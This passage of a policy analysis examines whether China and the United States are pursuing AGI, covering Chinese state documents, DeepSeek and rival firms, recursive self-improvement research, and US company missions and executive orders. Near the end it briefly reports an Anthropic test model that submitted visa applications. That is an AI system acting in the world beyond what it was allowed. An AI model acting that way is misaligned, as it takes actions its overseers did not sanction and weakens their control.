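Johnson interprets some documents as being about AGI even though they do not mention it. One example is his account of the June 2025 ministry meeting, where the ministry told industrial planners to coordinate "general large models and industry-specific large models". "General" here means the opposite of "industry-specific", so a general large model is one that can do many kinds of task, such as the model behind an ordinary chatbot. The Jamestown Foundation article treats the phrase as evidence that AGI had entered national industrial strategy, but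 by that standard a company would be adopting AGI whenever it used an ordinary chatbot.

He again uses the term too broadly when he describes the AI+ Opinions. He says they contain "AGI-linked targets", promote "AGI-adjacent capabilities" and make "applied AGI" a benchmark, but none of these phrases comes from the State Council.

The start of Johnson's timeline is also contradictory. He quotes *tongyong rengong zhineng* from the 2017 plan as proof that AGI was within its scope, but two pages later he writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short of invoking" that term. If the term in the plan means AGI, the goal was explicit from the beginning, whereas he claims it emerged gradually. A looser meaning would make the plan poor evidence that the state was pursuing AGI at all.

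Oddly, he leaves out what may be his best evidence, the Politburo meeting of April 2023, which Sinolytics' *Chasing artificial general intelligence* (2025) cites as a sign of growing official interest. (Sinolytics, a consultancy, nevertheless says that China has not officially made AGI a national goal.) Once that meeting is included, the term appears and disappears over the years:

| Date | Document or meeting | *Tongyong rengong zhineng* | Johnson's treatment |
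|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | New Generation AI Development Plan | Present, in a research item | Quotes it, then says policy of the time lacked the term |
| October 2018 | Politburo study session | Absent | "presupposed AGI ambitions" |
| April 2023 | Politburo meeting | Present | Not mentioned |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session | Absent | "tacit endorsement" |
| August 2025 | AI+ Opinions | Absent | "AGI-linked targets" |
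| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | Present, in one clause | Came after his article |

Johnson treats AGI as an explicit goal when an official text mentions it and as an implied goal when the text doesn't, so almost no official text could count against his view. He also quotes the chief executive of Alibaba, who called AGI a certainty, to show what "the Party-state" believes, but an executive can believe this whether or not the Politburo does.

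### What survives

The claim that China wants both frontier research and diffusion is well supported, since Xi asked for both in 2018 and again in 2025. Analysts who emphasise adoption can also accept it. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* finds that the 15th Five-Year Plan prioritises practical applications "rather than focusing exclusively on frontier innovation", which leaves room for frontier work. The plan also promises "extraordinary measures" to help China lead in AI, quantum technology and other fields, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026).

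Later evidence supports CSET's claim that China is pursuing several routes to general AI better than it supports Jamestown's claim that AGI is a priority. In March 2024 Wu Zhaohui, a vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said that China must explore general AI "in multiple ways", according to Hannas and colleagues. Two years later the Five-Year Plan adopted similar wording, mentioning *tongyong rengong zhineng* in the same sentence as multimodal AI, agents, robots and swarms. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. This supports the state-planning view, but it also suggests that Johnson was early in declaring AGI central to national policy in 2025.

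According to the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, the clause on AGI takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. It gives no date, budget or level of capability. The clause supports the claim that the state endorses research toward general AI and wants to keep several routes open, but it does not make AGI a top priority.

The leadership's own account of its AI policy is also hard to reconcile with AGI being a top priority. *习近平总书记指引人工智能发展与治理* ("General Secretary Xi Jinping guides AI development and governance"), by the Xinhua reporters Zhang, Sun and Gong (2026), traces a continuous policy from Xi's 2018 speech through three five-year plans. Johnson had argued for such continuity, but the policy the article describes leads to AI+, and the article does not mention AGI. Three days after it appeared in July 2026, Xi addressed the World AI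 Conference in Shanghai, and the four points in Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) concern open development and application, human control, cultural diversity and global governance. The Politburo returned to AI+ and the "intelligent economy" on 30 July, according to Jiemian News' *中共中央政治局：深入实施“人工智能+”行动，发展智能经济新形态* (2026).

Party publications do discuss much more powerful AI. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals of its own that threatened human survival, as jacquesthibs recounts. Someone among the Party's theorists evidently takes the possibility seriously, but the article presents it as a danger rather than a target for planners.

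## The view that China has no single goal: companies that aim at AGI and a state that wants applications

The adoption view and the state-planning view both rely mainly on official texts, which are a poor guide to what Chinese companies are trying to build. ChinaTalk ended its 2025 debate by saying that the question of whether China is racing to AGI "assumes a monolith where none exists". Some founders dreamed of AGI, policymakers wanted practical results, and investors wavered between scepticism and cautious optimism.

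In spring 2026, Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* made this view more specific. She calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" and describes Chinese work toward AGI as a bottom-up movement. In her account, founders and scientists began pursuing AGI for their own reasons, a shortage of chips shaped their work, and their ideas have gradually reached the leadership. The founders and scientists also disagree about what AGI is, which supports her earlier advice to specify what the term means and which people are being discussed.

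Founders can also talk about AGI without meaning it. In *Topology of “China AI”* (2025), the writer Afra interviewed an anonymous engineer at one of China's largest technology companies. Afra observed that the term brings prestige and government subsidies, and that few people in China seem to believe superintelligence is coming. The engineer agreed completely, and could think of perhaps one person in the industry who was genuinely committed to AGI, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek.

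### DeepSeek

Liang named AGI as his aim years before he needed outside investment, which DeepSeek first took in 2026. In May 2023, just after his hedge fund High-Flyer announced that it would build large models, he told DarkWaves that AGI was "probably one of the hardest things we can do next" (*The Madness of High-Flyer*, 2023).

The fullest record of Liang's thinking is a transcript of a meeting with investors on 20 May 2026, which spread online in July. Huxiu, a Chinese business site, published the whole text but warned that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it, and that software had transcribed the recording without separating the speakers. However, Li and Wen (2026), in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, report that an institution which invested in DeepSeek vouched for the contents. A month before the leak, Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip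 amid heated AI rivalry*, had also quoted a source who said that Liang had told investors he cared only about making models more intelligent. The general argument is therefore probably authentic, but the numbers are less reliable. In the extracts in Phoenix Tech's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), Liang puts China's lag behind the United States at six to 12 months, 12 to 18 months and two years, all in one passage.

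Liang told the investors that DeepSeek works only on the "main line" of AGI and that its products are by-products of that work. He described progress as a staircase. The first step was language models, followed by chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before it answers, and then agents. The next step is continual learning, in which a model keeps learning over a long period, as a person does. Liang thinks a model with that ability could do everything people can, including research on its own successor. He calls this point a "singularity" but expects a long, gradual change. The last step is robots that do housework and look after the elderly.

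Liang said this in a pitch to raise 50 billion yuan, so he had a reason to sound ambitious. DeepSeek's choices about its staff and models are better evidence. Liang said he sets no performance targets and tries to keep assigned projects below half of his employees' time. He has declined to build video generators, which he considers a good business, because he thinks they have nothing to do with the upper limit of intelligence. When DeepSeek's chatbot suddenly became popular in early 2025, the company made little effort to keep the new users.

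DeepSeek also gives away work it could keep for itself. In October 2026 it open-sourced DeepInfer, the software that runs its models for customers. Gao Xi, one of its research engineers, said the aim was to bring AGI sooner, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Open-Sources New Inference Framework to Help AGI Arrive Faster* (2026).

The terms of the share sale also suggest that Liang's talk of AGI is more than a pitch to investors. Tencent Tech's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切* (2026) puts the round at more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), of which Liang supplied 20 billion. He was the largest investor, and Jiang reports that his contribution keeps him in charge of the company's direction.

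Liang's "restraint", a word he uses often, requires less financial sacrifice than it seems to. He sets prices so that new hardware pays for itself in ten months, and he expects Nvidia chips to last five years, so a chip could earn back its cost about six times. He also told investors that if technical progress stopped, DeepSeek could focus entirely on selling access to its models, and that this business might be enough to support a listed company. His commitment to AGI looks real, but he has not had to choose between pursuing it and running a viable business.

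The engineer in Afra's interview says Liang is certain that AGI must be "sparse" like the human brain, which uses only a little energy for each thought. He says this belief explains DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts designs. It may, but Liang himself gives a simpler reason in the transcript, which is that cheaper computation lets him train a bigger model.

### The other companies

There is less evidence about DeepSeek's rivals. In the table below, the quotations come from ChinaTalk's debate, and most of the descriptions of technical work come from Qian.

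| Company | Position on AGI | Later or related work |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Eddie Wu, early 2025: the "ultimate goal is to achieve AGI". September 2025: AGI is certain, and superintelligence is the goal | RynnBrain, a model for controlling robots |
| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin, by early 2025: AGI is "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years" | More work on coding agents |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Tang Jie, by early 2025: plan for AGI with an "aim to lead the world" | Coding agents, then early work on AI for the physical world |
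| MiniMax | Yan Junjie, by early 2025: the road to AGI is like the Long March | Models that combine text, images and sound; coding agents |
| ByteDance | By spring 2026: world models are one path to AGI | Investment in world models |
| Tencent | Its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, spoke at an AGI summit in January 2026 | Investment in world models; 10 billion yuan in DeepSeek |
| Baidu | Robin Li, by early 2025: today's best AI is "far from AGI" | Continued investment in its own models and AI platforms |

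Wu's interest in AGI is openly commercial. He argued in early 2025 that wages make up half of the world's output, so AI that could do most of what people do would create the largest industry. Alibaba rents out the computing power that such AI would run on, so his forecasts promote its cloud business whether or not they come true. But Alibaba has also committed a lot of money to data centres.

Zhipu is harder to judge. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, gave his most detailed account of how to reach AGI in an interview just before the company sold shares to the public. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* recounts a summit called AGI-Next that Zhipu and Tsinghua University held in January 2026, where Tang and Yang Zhilin appeared with Yao and Alibaba's Lin Junyang, but naming a conference after AGI takes little commitment. Qian accepts that some of this talk is hype, but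 she points out that university and state-linked scientists describe much the same route as Zhang, which suggests more than coordinated messaging. That is good reason to think people at Zhipu believe the idea. But Zhipu has seldom had to choose between AGI research and revenue, because customers pay for its main research subject, coding agents, so it's unclear which the company would put first.

MiniMax's Yan talks about AGI, but other Chinese companies widely regard MiniMax as purely commercial. The company also said in February 2026 that AI was generating 80% of its newly committed code, the kind of automation that American laboratories see as a step toward AGI.

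ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Tencent, a games and messaging company, have large businesses to protect. Both have invested relatively heavily in world models, which predict how an environment will change after an action. Such models could help a robot plan, but they could also improve games and video, so the investment doesn't show whether either company is aiming for AGI or applications. Tencent's stake in DeepSeek may be a cheap way to have a share in AGI without risking the whole company on it.

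Some executives reject AGI as a goal. Li has said that nobody yet knows how to reach it, and Kai-Fu Lee's start-up 01.AI has backed away from building its own foundation models. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, says that China applies AI to practical problems while Americans seek answers to philosophical questions about human and superhuman existence. His opinion matters because DeepSeek and others increasingly rely on Huawei's chips.

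Qian reports that many Chinese researchers in AI governance think only DeepSeek, and now perhaps Zhipu, is truly pursuing AGI. That view is probably too strict, given how consistently Yang has described Moonshot's purpose and how specific Wu has been. But DeepSeek is the only company whose stated goal has visibly led it to turn down business.

Investors have become more optimistic about Chinese AI start-ups since ChinaTalk's debate. In early 2025 the Skeptic could say that no major Chinese start-up other than DeepSeek was worth more than $3.3 billion. By June 2026, according to Jiang, Moonshot was worth $30 billion, DeepSeek about $59 billion and Zhipu $95 billion. Some of that money may be a bet on sales of coding tools and chatbots, so it is stronger evidence that investors believe in Chinese AI companies than that they believe in AGI.

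### The turn to self-improvement

During 2026 Chinese developers began to speak openly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. In March Luo Fuli, who leads model development at the phone and car maker Xiaomi, predicted at the state-backed Zhongguancun Forum that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. She told a room full of policymakers and investors that developers could already see "an implementable and actionable path" to it (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI’s holy grail*). Zhipu's plan for a "fully self-training" model is part of the same trend. Liang told his investors that DeepSeek's next model was meant first to make the company's own developers more productive, which he called the fastest way to AGI.

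Some Chinese work on automating AI research began before the term "recursive self-improvement" came into use there. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, described a system that records how AI agents use tools and feeds the records back into training. The system also found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Qian notes that the institute never called this recursive self-improvement and explained it partly in terms of the AI+ targets. MiniMax did not use the term for its automated coding either. Qian doubts that either organization was hiding anything, because automating research is useful whatever one believes about AGI.

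A year later, 35 Chinese researchers, including some from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, used the term in the title of a paper, *The Last AI Built by Humans: Toward Genuine Recursive Self-Improvement*. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) summarises the paper's five levels. At Level 1, AI carries out improvements that people have designed. At Level 2, it finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them. Levels 3 and 4 give it control over what it learns next and how it adapts once in use. At Level 5, it can redesign the improvement process.

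The researchers sorted 491 papers into these levels and placed 75.4% in the lowest two and 5.9% in the highest. They treat sustained improvement from one generation of models to the next as an unsolved problem. Even at Level 5, people could still set the system's objectives, protect the tests, control its resources and veto a release.

The paper shows that researchers at leading Chinese institutions take self-improvement seriously as a goal. ByteDance employees helped write it, but it is not a company business plan, and their involvement reveals little about how much computing power ByteDance devotes to the subject.

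### Whether China has its own theory of self-improvement

Qian describes an American view in which the decisive feedback loop runs inside a data centre, and whoever starts it first could gain a large lead within months.

The Chinese picture she describes includes AI that acts in the physical world. In Zhang Peng's version, engineers first build a "brain" that can handle language and images and judge physical situations, then give it hands and feet. The system predicts what an action will do, acts, and updates its model from the result to improve its next prediction. Wu says a body might matter because even the largest datasets contain only what people have already expressed, so an AI needs new experience to surpass them. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, who began studying robots of this kind in the 1980s, goes further. He thinks genuine intelligence appears only when a system can perceive the world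 and act in it.

Such a loop would run slowly, because a robot takes longer to repeat a task than a computer takes to run a program. It would also suit China, which has many factories and too few advanced chips. Qian thinks that the chip shortage, official interest in applications and sincere belief have probably reinforced one another. She makes the same point about American laboratories, whose theory favours the countries and companies with the most chips.

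Evidence since her article makes the national contrast look weaker. Liang's staircase puts robots after the self-improving model, and he told investors that starting with robots would be exhausting. He also said that world models have little bearing on the upper limit of intelligence at this stage. The 35 researchers also consider coding the clearest route to self-improvement, because tests can quickly show whether a software change works, while feedback in robotics is slower and more expensive. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on robot skills, cites the roadmap as naming embodied intelligence (AI in a physical body) as an application.

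Researchers outside China are also interested in robots that improve themselves. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the subject from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, has co-authors at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Xiaomi, as well as at Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Stanford. The disagreement now seems to be between research traditions as much as between countries. Scientists such as Zhang Bo treat a body as part of general intelligence, while Liang thinks general intelligence will make robots easier to build.

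If AGI needs long experience of the physical world, Chinese companies could use their country's factories to provide it, which would make up for some of their shortage of chips. Otherwise, DeepSeek and Zhipu are on much the same path as OpenAI, with far less computing power.

### How far companies can depart from state goals

The state has little control over DeepSeek through ownership. Before the funding round, there was speculation that the state semiconductor fund would lead it. In the end, according to Tencent Tech's list of investors, the National AI Industry Investment Fund put in 1 billion yuan, about 2% of the total and a twentieth of what Liang invested. Zhipu depends more on public money, and several state-led funds invested in it in March 2025. State finance also tends to favour applications. A five-year programme that the Bank of China announced in January 2025 offers 1 trillion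 yuan for AI, but the money is also meant for robots, new materials and biomanufacturing, so a company seeking it has reason to present itself as useful to industry.

Officials also have influence through procurement and share listings. Procurement preferences for domestic products matter most to companies that sell to government offices and state-owned firms, and less to DeepSeek, which does not seek out customers. Companies from mainland China must file with the national securities regulator before they list in Hong Kong, as MiniMax has done. Once a company is listed, public shareholders may push it toward products more than the regulator does, because they expect revenue.

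Chips are a much tighter constraint. Liang told investors that DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. He thought he would need 50,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a model as large as the biggest American ones. He is buying Huawei's chips partly to help Huawei improve the software for them. DeepSeek's pursuit of AGI therefore also serves the state's aim of self-reliance, although Liang would clearly like Nvidia chips too. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* describes him as convinced that machine intelligence is the only problem worth solving now, but adds that whether DeepSeek can solve it "might not be up to them".

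The engineer whom Afra interviewed describes the relationship between AI companies and the government as fairly loose. He says that Hangzhou's propaganda department has to approve DeepSeek's public statements and that leading companies have direct channels to ministries, but that officials have learned that too much control can kill a company. He is a single anonymous source, but if he is right about the approvals, DeepSeek's public silence on a subject is poor evidence of what its researchers are doing.

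Companies and laboratories also have room to interpret the state's goals. According to Qian, state-backed laboratories justify research on AGI by connecting it to AI+, much as the Shanghai Innovation Institute did. A laboratory that builds research agents can truthfully describe them as tools for science, one of the six fields in the AI+ Opinions. The state and the AGI companies have had little open conflict over their goals so far, so it is hard to know which would give way. A serious test would be an order to move scarce chips from training frontier models to serving industrial customers.

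### Whether companies alone can make a race

China and the United States could be in a race to AGI even if Beijing mainly wants applications, because a race does not require a decision by Beijing. American companies are building AGI without a government order. If DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu are also trying to build it, and companies on each side speed up when the other releases a better model, then they are racing regardless of the Five-Year Plan. The lack of a Chinese Manhattan Project, which Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke emphasise, does not rule out this kind of race.

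The reply holds only if rivals actually set the companies' pace, and DeepSeek does not clearly fit. Liang says his staff seldom work overtime. He expects to release even his strongest models for anyone to use, and says his only worry about competitors who deploy them is that they might do it badly. Gao Xi described the opponent in AI competition as "the passing time" rather than other developers. Fear of losing does not seem to drive Liang, but he told investors that he wanted to cut the lag behind the United States to six months and then three, and perhaps overtake American companies in some areas.

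Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax fit the idea of a race better, because they all sell models and are expanding their work on coding agents. But much of their competition is with one another, and it would probably continue if OpenAI disappeared, just as American laboratories would go on competing without DeepSeek.

The contest with the United States is also very uneven. Liang estimates that he has a twentieth of the American computing power, which is enough to follow closely but makes it hard to lead. Beijing could change that by concentrating chips in one or two companies. It could also slow the companies down, since it licenses their public models and can restrict the chips they import. So even if the race began without a state decision, it could continue only if the state allowed it.

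## What American companies and the US government aim at

The four questions about China, on goals, timing, money and rivalry, also apply to the United States, where companies and the government answer them differently. The leading companies want AGI or superintelligence, mostly expect it within years, and compete mainly with one another. The government is preoccupied with beating China, but it seldom mentions AGI in its AI strategies, which concern leadership, exports and adoption.

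### What the companies want to build

OpenAI's 2018 charter states that the company's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is a lower standard than matching people at essentially all mental work. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI in the traditional sense and was beginning to aim at superintelligence. That October he set dates for automating the company's own research, with an AI "intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Reaching the second target would bring OpenAI close to recursive self-improvement.

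Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, mostly avoids the term AGI, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers "powerful AI". His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running in millions of copies, like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". That is closer to superintelligence than to AGI. The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 states the company's mission as ensuring that the world "safely makes the transition through transformative AI". Taken literally, that mission concerns how such AI arrives, so a company could pursue it without building any. Anthropic builds it because of what it calls a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier.

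Google DeepMind discusses AGI as an engineering goal. In April 2025 its researchers wrote that AGI, which they defined as AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks, could arrive within the coming years. In a paper on safety, they planned for a more capable system, one as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They thought it plausible that someone would build one by 2030.

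Meta's stated goal is superintelligence, but its leaders seem to mean different things by the word. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg promised to bring everyone "personal superintelligence", an assistant that knows its users well and helps them pursue their own aims. He contrasted this with other companies' plans to automate all valuable work. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, means something much more powerful. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that Wang warned late in 2026 that superintelligence was coming soon, and that he found it hard to imagine people controlling a system 1,000 times smarter than they are.

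Elon Musk's xAI gives its mission as understanding the universe, which makes AGI a means to that end. Musk merged the company into SpaceX in February 2026, and the announcement mentioned making "a sentient sun". He has also put the chance of xAI's Grok 5 model achieving AGI at 10% and rising. It is difficult to say what would count as understanding the universe or making a sentient sun, and xAI's statements are the weakest evidence of the five.

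### Belief, money and rivals

These companies have backed their forecasts by spending enormous sums on data centres, although these also serve ordinary chatbots. Their products are more mixed evidence of a commitment to AGI. In 2025 OpenAI released Sora, a kind of video app that DeepSeek has chosen not to build, and in January 2026 it announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. OpenAI can reasonably argue that it needs the revenue to train larger models. But DeepSeek has shown a clearer commitment to AGI than OpenAI has, if commitment is judged by willingness to turn down business.

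American AI companies usually set their pace in response to other American companies. In December 2025, two weeks after Google released its Gemini 3 model, Altman declared a "code red" inside OpenAI and told staff to put improvements to ChatGPT ahead of other projects. He was defending a product that people already used, so this is better evidence of competition over chatbots than of a race to AGI. Anthropic's bet also depends on what other developers will do, and most of the developers level with or ahead of it have been American.

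American companies mention China more when they ask Washington for something. In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House proposals for the government's AI strategy. It described DeepSeek as state-subsidised and state-controlled, and asked for relief from US states' AI laws and for freedom to train models on copyrighted material. Those measures would help OpenAI against any competitor, including Google. This supports Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's argument that American companies use China to justify a race among themselves, though a company can sincerely fear China and also find that fear useful.

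### The proposal for a Manhattan Project

The most direct attempt to make AGI a government goal came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In November 2024, the first of its annual recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and it wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies its highest priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

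The proposal for a programme funded by Congress defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, which would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second half of that definition describes superintelligence, which is very different from a system that only matches people. Congress would therefore have had to pay for the programme without knowing which of the two systems would complete it.

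Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely soon pointed out that the commission's report offered little evidence for this. In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Wang (who had not yet joined Meta), raised a different objection. It argued that China would not sit by while the United States built a decisive weapon, and that an American crash programme would invite sabotage or escalation. This objection holds even if Helberg was right about China. A Chinese government with no interest in AGI might also become interested if it saw such a programme under way.

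Congress did not create the programme in either of the next two annual defence acts. In its 2025 report, the commission instead proposed a national goal in quantum computing. Helberg went to the State Department, where he launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other materials that AI depends on. According to Giella, the department now calls Pax Silica its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", but it remains an agreement about supply chains.

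### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025, eight months after the commission's report. Its opening sentence says the United States is in a race "to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan says the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military advantages. An ecosystem in this sense includes chips, software, standards and customers, so a country could win without anyone building AGI. The plan mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence.

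America's AI Action Plan has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure and international policy. Much of the innovation part is about getting people to use AI. The plan suggests that the main bottleneck may be "limited and slow adoption of AI, particularly within large, established organizations", rather than a lack of good models. It proposes regulatory sandboxes, shared standards for particular industries and worker training, and has separate sections on adoption by civilian agencies and the armed forces. The infrastructure part covers faster permits for data centres, more electricity and domestic chip factories.

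The plan also calls for selling American technology to friendly countries and enforcing export controls against China more strictly. An executive order issued the same day, which Ballotpedia reproduces in *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, set up a programme for groups of companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, models and applications. This lets the administration measure success by how much of the world uses American products, which is unrelated to AGI.

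America's AI Action Plan also asks agencies to fund research into new paradigms that could advance AI's capabilities, and says the United States should make such breakthroughs first. Someone who already believed that Washington was pursuing AGI could quote this section as evidence, much as the Jamestown Foundation quoted the research passages in China's AI+ Opinions. Both governments want new kinds of AI, but neither document sets human-level AI as a target.

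The omission of AGI is more significant in the American plan because companies had urged the idea on its drafters. In a March 2025 submission, Anthropic told the White House to expect powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The plan included several policies that Anthropic favoured, including more testing of frontier models for security risks, but left out this forecast. In June 2026, the White House summarised the plan as a call to find and remove regulations that hindered American leadership.

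### The Genesis Mission and the defence act

President Trump also invoked the Manhattan Project in November 2025, but his aim was to use AI for scientific research. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), describes a "race for global technology dominance" in AI that requires an effort comparable in urgency and ambition to that project. Trump told the Department of Energy to connect the computers and datasets of its national laboratories in a single platform, train scientific models on the data, and build agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The department had to propose at least 20 problems for the platform in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology, critical materials and quantum science.

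The Genesis Mission is an ambitious programme to use AI in science, which is also the first of the six fields in China's AI+ Opinions. The executive order that launched it does not mention AGI. Agents that automate research might one day help to build better AI, but Trump directed them at physics, chemistry and biology. In December 2025 the Department of Energy signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which do want AGI. The agreements make these companies suppliers to a science programme and do not commit the department to their goals.

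The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to form an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee of senior officials. The committee must study where advanced AI is heading, including the possibility of AGI, and what rival countries are doing to develop the same technology. It must also propose how the armed forces should adopt and govern such systems while people keep the power to override them. Its report to Congress is due early in 2027.

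The act shows that American lawmakers take AGI seriously enough to want military planning for it, but a government can study AGI because it fears that a rival or a private company will build it. The act doesn't set a date for an American AGI or fund building one. The Pentagon's July 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each, were for applying the companies' models to defence work rather than building AGI.

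Two later orders continued to use the language of competition for ordinary purposes. In *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump opposed state AI laws, which he said would stand in the way of victory. The White House issued the second order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, in June 2026. It told agencies to protect federal systems from AI-enabled attacks and to work with companies on security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

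| Text | Language about competition | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | A race for "global dominance" | Deregulation, adoption, infrastructure and exports |
| Genesis Mission order, November 2025 | A "race for global technology dominance" | An AI platform for federal science |
| Order on state laws, December 2025 | A "race with adversaries for supremacy" | Fewer and more uniform rules for AI companies |
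| Defence authorisation act, December 2025 | A study of what rivals are doing | Military planning for advanced AI, including AGI |
| Order on advanced AI, June 2026 | The United States "continues to lead the world" | Cybersecurity, with continued adoption |

### The September 2026 order: a new name

On 29 September 2026 Trump appeared to go much further when he announced an era of "Super Intelligence". Stanciuc recounts that Trump had tried out the name only about a week earlier at the UN General Assembly, where he complained that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then polled his followers on social media, and about 65% of more than 50,000 votes were for "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence". The poll is the only consultation the order cites.

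Giella quotes its definition, which covers the "technologies and systems encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in an existing federal statute. The statute applies to any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives set by people, including spam filters and programs that recommend films. Jennifer Dickey, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, concluded that the immediate change was "linguistic". She explains in *AI by any other name?* that existing contracts and regulations keep their wording, and laws that mention AI keep their meaning.

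The order's preamble is bolder, describing today's leading systems as "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence". Even this is weak evidence that Washington has adopted superintelligence as a goal, because it presents superintelligence as something American companies have already begun to deliver. Sam Altman and Alexandr Wang use the word for systems they expect in the future.

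A legal definition could have more effect. According to Dickey, the draft due from Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had to cover a federal definition of super intelligence, possible changes to existing laws that refer to AI, and any further executive action. The 60-day deadline passed on 28 November. On 6 December Giella still gave the borrowed definition and reported no replacement. Kratsios may have submitted a draft privately, but no public text suggested that the administration meant anything narrower than AI in general.

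The missing definition matters because some members of Congress want to ban superintelligence in the usual sense of the word. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) covers a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who also want to create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Combining their ban with the order's definition would outlaw nearly all AI. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has said that Congress will reserve the term for frontier models at or near superintelligence.

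Federal agencies have meanwhile started calling existing AI work "Super Intelligence". Giella found that the Department of Energy announced Genesis Mission awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", though half of the 12 projects it listed still had "AI" in their names. One project builds a system of agents to reason about what lies underground. This may be useful to geologists, but the new label does not bring it closer to superintelligence.

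### The October task force

On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) quotes its purpose as ensuring that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and protecting Americans' interests. The other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, and none of them runs a laboratory or an agency that builds AI models.

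Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that the White House AI task force would assess risks and opportunities while preventing overregulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). At its first meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter and began a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. It asked the president's council of science advisers to study risks to cybersecurity and infrastructure, risks from biology and dual-use technology, and risks in "model control and accountability", according to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026).

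*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) notes that the task force's members discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting. Emil Michael of the Pentagon is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and other failures. The first incident to draw the task force's attention involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification or a failure to take responsibility.

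Unlike the September order, the task force changes policy somewhat. The administration had mostly spoken of safety rules as an obstacle to winning, but it now also wants to know when companies lose control of their systems. In *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, sees the task force as a way both to keep the American lead and to identify new dangers. Neither purpose requires the government to seek AGI, although worrying about control of models makes more sense if one expects them to become very capable.

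### Whether Washington shares the companies' goal

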